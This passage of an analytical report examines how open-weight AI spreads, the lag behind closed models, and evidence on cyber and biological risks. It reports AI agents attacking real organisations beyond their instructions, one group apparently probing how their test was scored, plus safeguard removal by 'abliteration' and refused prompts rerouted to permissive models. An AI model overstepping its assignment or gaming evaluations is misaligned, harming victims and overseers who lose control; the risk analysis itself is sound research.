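|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General (ECI) | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | General | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |

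The three- and four-month figures look a little low. In May 2026, Epoch AI also found that open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in that edition, scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, and less than two points above GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. The margin of error for a single model is about ten points wide, so a lag of a few months is hard to measure precisely. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the 2026 evidence. The cyber readings from July and October use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

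All these lags are based on closed models that open ones have already matched, so they also don't show when an open model will match today's best closed models. AISI makes this point about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Open models may take longer than usual to match a jump of that size.

On this evidence, the third premise is right that capabilities become widely held. If a frontier model has a capability in January, anyone with suitable hardware will probably be able to download a model with a similar capability by summer or autumn. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates this lag at about six months and predicts that it will last. The essay presents the lag as somewhat reassuring, because closed models could give people that long to notice a danger and prepare.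 That time is useful only if someone tests the closed model for the danger soon after its release.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models with open weights but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also withheld the weights of their best models, the number of holders would grow much more slowly, even though just as many developers could build such models.

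### No recall

The developer of a closed model can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, because people can copy the file, share it and run it on private computers. Deleting the original download doesn't affect those copies. Nobody can count the people who have them, so growth in their number can't be compared with growth in compute.

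Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. One method, "abliteration", alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, but they show that removing safeguards is routine.

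*Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses these risks alongside the benefits of open weights for research and wider access. Permanence is also a benefit, because a hospital that builds a tool on an open-weight model knows that the developer can't change or discontinue the model. The hospital can also keep patients' data on its own computers. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

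A published model also gets cheaper to run as hardware improves. If performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, the same work would cost about a fifth as much after four years. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider who could afford to use it several years later as well as who can use it now.

### What it takes to run one

Downloading a leading open-weight model is much easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than 30 of them just to load the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

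In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run at home on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release. For example, Google's Gemma 2 27B, from June 2024, scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a year before, and took a tenth of the compute to train. At one byte per parameter, it needs 27 gigabytes of memory. There is no comparable measurement from late 2026, so the delay may have changed.

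Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects that people who fear open weights forget about this hardware. In 4o4-ai's summary of his argument, a downloaded model is less effective than the original service unless its holder also has the compute and tools to run it. Someone with one rented server can't do as much with the same model as a company with a million chips.

The strength of this objection depends on how many copies somebody wants to run. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt on one of its simulated networks would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents. Running that many copies of GLM-5.2 for 100 million tokens each would cost about $55,000, which a criminal gang could afford. A million copies would cost $46 million,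 and finding enough available chips would be difficult at any price. Compute therefore limits very large operations by small groups but does little to stop modest ones.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are less capable than the best closed models, so their low prices don't necessarily make them good value. But they were still cheaper on tasks that both models in each comparison always solved. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and calculated a cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The figures were $12.50 for the older Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference between two models only five months apart.

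### Matching the test and doing the work

Open-weight models may be further behind closed models in practice than on benchmarks. Developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a high score weaker evidence of ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The table compares GLM-5.2 with three closed models released before it.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
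|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME), public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond), public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified), public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Translating software (PortBench), private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 was level with the frontier on the public mathematics and science tests. It did much worse on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and CAISI checks the result against hidden tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below Opus 4.6 on this benchmark, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

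Difficulty could also explain the difference in scores, because the mathematics and science tests are close to saturated, while PortBench is harder as well as private. CAISI's results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. Either way, tests on which all the models score above 90 per cent are poor evidence that open models have caught up.

Customers' behaviour is some evidence on the other side. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, accept that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement at its release in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because these models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. If so, open models in 2026 were still behind in real work but had become useful for it. A six-month lag on benchmarks might be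 nine or twelve months in a demanding job, which would delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it.

### More actors at a given level, higher levels for the leaders

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, for the leaders as well as everyone else. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of training data a model needs.

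If all developers used the same methods and their budgets stayed constant, small developers would keep reaching the leaders' old levels while the leaders continued to advance. The leaders pull further ahead when they increase their spending faster than others or keep better methods to themselves. In the table, methods improve 3x a year and chips 1.49x, while the cost of the record training run grows 3.5x a year, the rate Epoch AI has found.

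| Year | Cost of matching the year-0 model | Cost of the record run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $350 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $4.3 billion |
| 4 | $250,000 | $15 billion |

By the fourth year, a university department could train a model that once only a large company could have trained, but almost nobody could afford to train a record-setting one. People can therefore cite different columns of the same table to argue that AI is spreading to everyone or that it is concentrating in a few companies.

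The data clearly show the access effect, but they also show that the leading models have kept improving. When GLM-5.2 reached 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. It is less clear whether the leaders are pulling further ahead. The average gap on the ECI was 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in May 2026, and the index is too imprecise to make that difference meaningful. Even a constant gap can matter more as models improve. Each doubling of METR's time horizon has corresponded to about 4 ECI points, so an 8-point gap means the leader can handle tasks about four times as long. That might be four hours instead of one, or later four weeks instead of one.

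The developers of the best open models are also better funded than typical followers. Z.ai, for example, was worth $65 billion in July 2026. A group still on its 2023 budget would have fallen much further behind the frontier, even though its models would have improved.

A leading developer loses its advantage on a task where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. Further improvement adds almost nothing, so any developer can match the best. A harmful task could have a ceiling too. If a freely available model can already guide somebody through every step, a company's better model doesn't make the free one less capable, although it might help with defence.

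### A wider gap in research

The leaders could also pull further ahead by using their models to do AI research. Pilz and colleagues note in a footnote that sufficiently capable models might allow this, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it may have begun. Open-weight developers can use AI assistance too, but with weaker models and far fewer chips for experiments.

Published lags could miss the start of such a change because they are measured from a closed model's release date. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the published lag is four months, but open developers reached that capability seven months after the company's own researchers did.

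The gap in ability can also widen a lot while the lag in months grows only a little. Suppose open models start 8 ECI points behind and keep gaining 14 points a year, while the leaders double their pace to 28. After one year the gap has grown from 8 points to 22, and the leaders' time horizon has gone from four times as long as the open models' to about 45 times as long. The lag has grown only from about seven months to just over nine, because the leaders passed through the open models' current level so quickly. The open models still reach any fixed level of capability on the same date as they would have if the leaders had not sped up.

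## Evidence on dangerous capabilities

Researchers test dangerous skills separately because a model that gets better at mathematics or office work doesn't necessarily get better at anything dangerous. Most of their evidence concerns cyberattacks and biology, where AI might help a few people harm many. On written tests and in simulations, models have improved in both fields as their general capability has risen. The one large laboratory trial found a much smaller effect, and the harm documented to date is far from catastrophic.

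### Hacking skill

The UK's AISI estimates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software, using self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent success for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.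 Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. AISI couldn't yet tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Six long tasks are not many, and AISI timed human experts on only part of its collection, using estimates for the rest. The February figure is still fairly robust, since leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

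For METR's software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months at the same success rate, so hacking and software skill have grown at similar speeds. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this is because hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, without developers training for it. The results by developer are consistent with this, as two rival companies made similar jumps within weeks of each other. No model could do AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported success rates of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, compared with 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

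If AISI is right, a developer can't easily build a better coding model without building a better hacking tool. That would also apply to open-weight developers, who trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

### The 32-step attack

A real attack takes dozens of steps in the right order, which short tasks don't test. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines figures from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's later update, and Digital Watch.

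| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | not given |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with 26 to 88 per cent, so the table isn't enough to reliably rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the newer version of Mythos Preview is unlikely to be luck. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

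AISI doesn't sell a model, which makes its results better evidence than a developer's own. But its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because they have no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

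### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger levels for the company's own models, of which the highest is Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra, launched about seven months after that model, as the company's first at the Critical level.

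A company's verdict on its own product calls for some caution, since it could overstate a model's power to advertise it or understate it to avoid restrictions. But Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large increase. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes its tests against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, which are more realistic targets than AISI's networks. Success on the easy tasks rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 63 per cent for Astra. On the medium tasks it rose from 15 to 30 per cent, so Astra still failed most of them.

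The designation describes the model without its safeguards. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, and the publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. The public therefore can't simply buy the version OpenAI tested, although people sometimes get around safeguards.

### Biology on paper

AI systems overtook biologists on written tests in early 2025. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts correctly answer 21.1 per cent of the text questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, places Beam among the highest scorers on the test. It also warns that the test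 measures knowledge, not whether a model's advice improves anyone's laboratory results.

Tests of longer tasks show a similar pattern. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets problems that need both biology and programming, and finds that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, which lets people use specialised tools they couldn't have used before and lets experts try far more designs. As with hacking, some of the danger comes from progress in general skills such as programming.

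A model's high score still doesn't show that it makes a person more capable. Researchers measure this improvement, called uplift, by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, describes two early studies that found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over using the internet. RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans drawn up with and without AI. A 2026 study then found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. The studies set different tasks, so their results don't give a growth rate, but chance or access to a search engine probably doesn't explain the newer result.

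### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

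The five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no training except in safety and the use of AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

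The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about 6 per cent of the time.

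Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, too few to support a firm conclusion about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would complete it without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

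Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced success, though the model gave an 85.5 per cent probability that it helped. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of participants completed that sequence without AI, this implies a success rate of 8.7 per cent with AI (range 4.5 to 15.5 per cent).

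AI helped participants more with starting tasks than with finishing them. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI found it less helpful by the end of the trial than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

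The result surprised experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), who had expected 12 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

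The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Making a dangerous virus would be harder than the trial's tasks, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But the models were from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and the best models have improved considerably since. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on aspects of the design, but had no authority over the design.

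*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. No laboratory trial newer than the one by Hong and colleagues appears to have been published, and the September 2026 review still relied on theirs for its laboratory evidence. Nobody has published a comparable test of 2026 models. The trial by Hong and colleagues also excluded trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

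### Anthropic's changing assessment

Anthropic's own assessments are more recent and more worrying. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed CB-2, one of its danger thresholds, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. But it also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

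The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* reports that in September, Anthropic described its older models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, as "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain" for its current models, and it has restricted their use for a wide range of biological research. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* reports that the company still rates the risk of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons as low, but not zero.

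Opus 4 was also one of the models in the novice trial, and Anthropic's view is broadly consistent with the trial's findings about 2025. Any disagreement is about models that no independent laboratory trial has tested. Anthropic loses some legitimate customers by restricting biology, which is a reason to take its concern seriously, but failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one.

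### Attempts at biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five biological cases involving viruses and toxins. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes severe pain and fever (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). Anthropic linked the proposed research to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.

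In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift.

These cases are less clear-cut than headlines about bioweapons suggest. None of the accounts describes anyone making a weapon. Research on how a virus spreads can also help scientists develop vaccines or recognise a dangerous natural strain. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't always establish intent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". It withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement.

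The chikungunya case does show one way more developers could matter, since one careful developer can do little to stop a request that another will accept. When Claude refused prompts, the platform behind the request passed them to other AI models with more permissive safeguards. Its operator also regained access to Claude after Anthropic had banned the accounts.

### Criminal use

There is much more evidence of AI being used in cybercrime than in biology. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them used AI to make malware and other attack tools. Anthropic argues that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate an attack, not in technical skill. Ortutay reports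 that Anthropic also claims lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

The September report also covers scams, propaganda and state surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report links cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The Western Journal mentions six cases in which people used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons.

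This is good evidence that criminals and states use AI, but poor evidence of how much damage they do with it. A count of banned accounts doesn't measure victims or losses. It also leaves out people Anthropic didn't catch, customers of other companies, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer. A rise in bans could mean more crime or better detection.

### When developers' own agents got out

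In several incidents in 2026, AI agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. In an August investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible.

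Three Anthropic models also broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites.

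Testers outside the companies had the same problem. AISI disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later identified the model as Mythos 5. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI notified the affected users and tightened its control of internet access, and that the configurations it had tested were not available to the public. AISI's account is more credible because the incident could embarrass it.

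In simulated tests, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. This single comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it is evidence that more capable models will not automatically keep to their instructions.

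None of these incidents is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone, and none has a published damage estimate close to a billion dollars. Outside warfare, where the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of the weapon, no AI event of 2026 appears to have qualified as a critical incident. Financial losses are harder to establish than deaths because victims of cyberattacks often keep their losses private. The financial threshold also applies only to single events, so thousands of AI-assisted frauds could together cost billions of dollars without any of them counting as a critical incident.

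## Whether more holders means more catastrophe

Criminals and states already use AI, and no catastrophe has followed. The fourth premise, that more holders of more capable AI means more catastrophic harm, therefore rests on an argument about probability. In its simplest form, n people or organisations hold a dangerous capability, and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One holder gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all n get through it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

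1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a p of 1 in 10,000, chosen only for illustration.

| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

As long as the risk is small, it is about n × p, so ten times as many holders means roughly ten times the risk. Small risks also add up over time. With 100 holders, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is 26 per cent.

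People disagree about whether p stays the same as n grows, whether holders act independently, and whether later holders resemble earlier ones, but not about the algebra.

### If each holder becomes less dangerous

Better defences lower p. In the next table, the number of holders starts at 100 and grows fivefold each year. This growth rate is invented because nobody can count the holders of an open-weight model. The columns show the yearly risk if p stays at 1 in 10,000, halves each year, or falls to a fifth of its value each year.

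| Year | Holders | p constant | p halves | p falls fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 22% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12,500 | 71% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 62,500 | 99.8% | 32% | 1.0% |

If the number of holders rises fivefold while p falls fivefold, the overall risk stays the same, and if p falls further, the risk declines even as AI spreads. But p can also rise, because next year's holders will have better models. Showing that the risk is growing therefore requires evidence of how p is changing, as well as how many holders there are.

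The lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about p. If 10,000 holders each had a p of 1 in 10,000, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of three years without a catastrophe, so such a record would suggest that p is lower. With 100 holders, the chance would be 97 per cent. Even a long record without catastrophes would be evidence about older models. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios before estimating probabilities. This can uncover dangers that nobody had considered, but estimating the probabilities still depends on judgement.

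### Holders who affect each other

With 10,000 holders and a p of 1 in 10,000, the average is one catastrophe a year whether or not the holders act independently, but independence affects how the catastrophes are spread over time. If every holder ran the same model and a hidden flaw made all the copies fail together, the chance of any catastrophe in a given year would be 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 would happen at once.

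One attack could also change the chance of another by inspiring imitators or provoking a crackdown. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would respond by restricting open models. The anthrax letters of October 2001 killed five people, yet they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet, according to CTC Sentinel (2026).

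Astral Codex Ten concedes that bioterrorism may be too rare to provide this warning. If attempts came once a decade on average and AI took two years to go from the twofold to the thousandfold improvement, there would be an 82 per cent chance of no attempt in between. With one attempt a year, the chance would be 14 per cent. The essay predicts that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make a warning more likely but would also increase the danger.

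Harms of different kinds can also make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers a future in which cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons and unemployment interact and together amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, an epidemic would kill more people if a cyberattack had shut down the hospitals. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study. If he is right, adding up separate risks understates the danger, because no single holder has to cause the whole catastrophe.

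### Willing and able

A holder is dangerous only if both willing and able to cause a catastrophe. If one in 1,000 of the first 10,000 holders were willing, and a tenth of the willing would succeed in a given year, there would be ten willing holders and an average of one catastrophe a year. If 90,000 more holders were added, of whom only one in 100,000 was willing, the number of holders would grow tenfold but the average would rise only from 1 to 1.09. If a better model instead raised the success rate from a tenth to a half, the average would rise fivefold with no new holders.

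*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. It concludes that more frequent wars among smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm, with more confidence in a rise in the success rate than in a rise in attempts or severity. It adds that the true effect could be lower or significantly higher, especially in biology.

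Most terrorists have shown little interest in advanced weapons. Testing anything new takes time and exposes a group to infiltration. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS similarly expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), CSIS found that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade.

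Some terrorists already use AI, though. Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, for *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They described using leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. AI was also important in teaching them to weaponise drones. None of these uses has led to a mass-casualty attack of the kind AI safety experts warn about.

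Both accounts can be right. A group that prefers simple weapons may still use AI to make them more effective. This supports the fourth premise for ordinary violence, where many small gains could add up to many deaths, but it is weak evidence about pandemics or attacks on whole power grids.

### The vulnerable world

If a technology were destructive and easy enough to use, a few willing people could cause a catastrophe even if almost everyone else were harmless. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and many cities would probably be destroyed before the materials could be confiscated. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom regards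 as luck, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The hypothesis applies to a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. Some people in that world, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If one person in 100 million were like this, the group would have about 80 members.

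Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson objects in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups doing more damage over time with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. War on the Rocks (2026) argues the opposite, that ever-smaller groups are gaining the means of advanced violence and that freely available AI models will drive much of the danger.

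Hanson's objection works well against anyone who claims that such a trend already exists, but less well against Bostrom, whose argument needs only one exceptional invention. AI would create the kind of vulnerability Bostrom describes only if it removed the last hard step in making some weapon, or could do comparable damage through software alone. Models can supply instructions but not materials such as plutonium, and the novice laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work was still a serious obstacle with the models of mid-2025.

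### When one release is enough

Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster by misjudging a risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies actions that any member of a group can take alone. Until the late 1970s, for instance, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of an American magazine, the *Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

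In the model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each agent has a chance p of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as before. In the table, V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

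| Agents able to act | Chance that somebody acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 15 | 93% |

Publishing a model's weights is an action of this kind. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the decision rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards. Nobody can reverse a release, and a single one makes the other developers' caution useless. This means counting the developers who could publish such a model, perhaps the 15 or so near the frontier, rather than the thousands who might download it.

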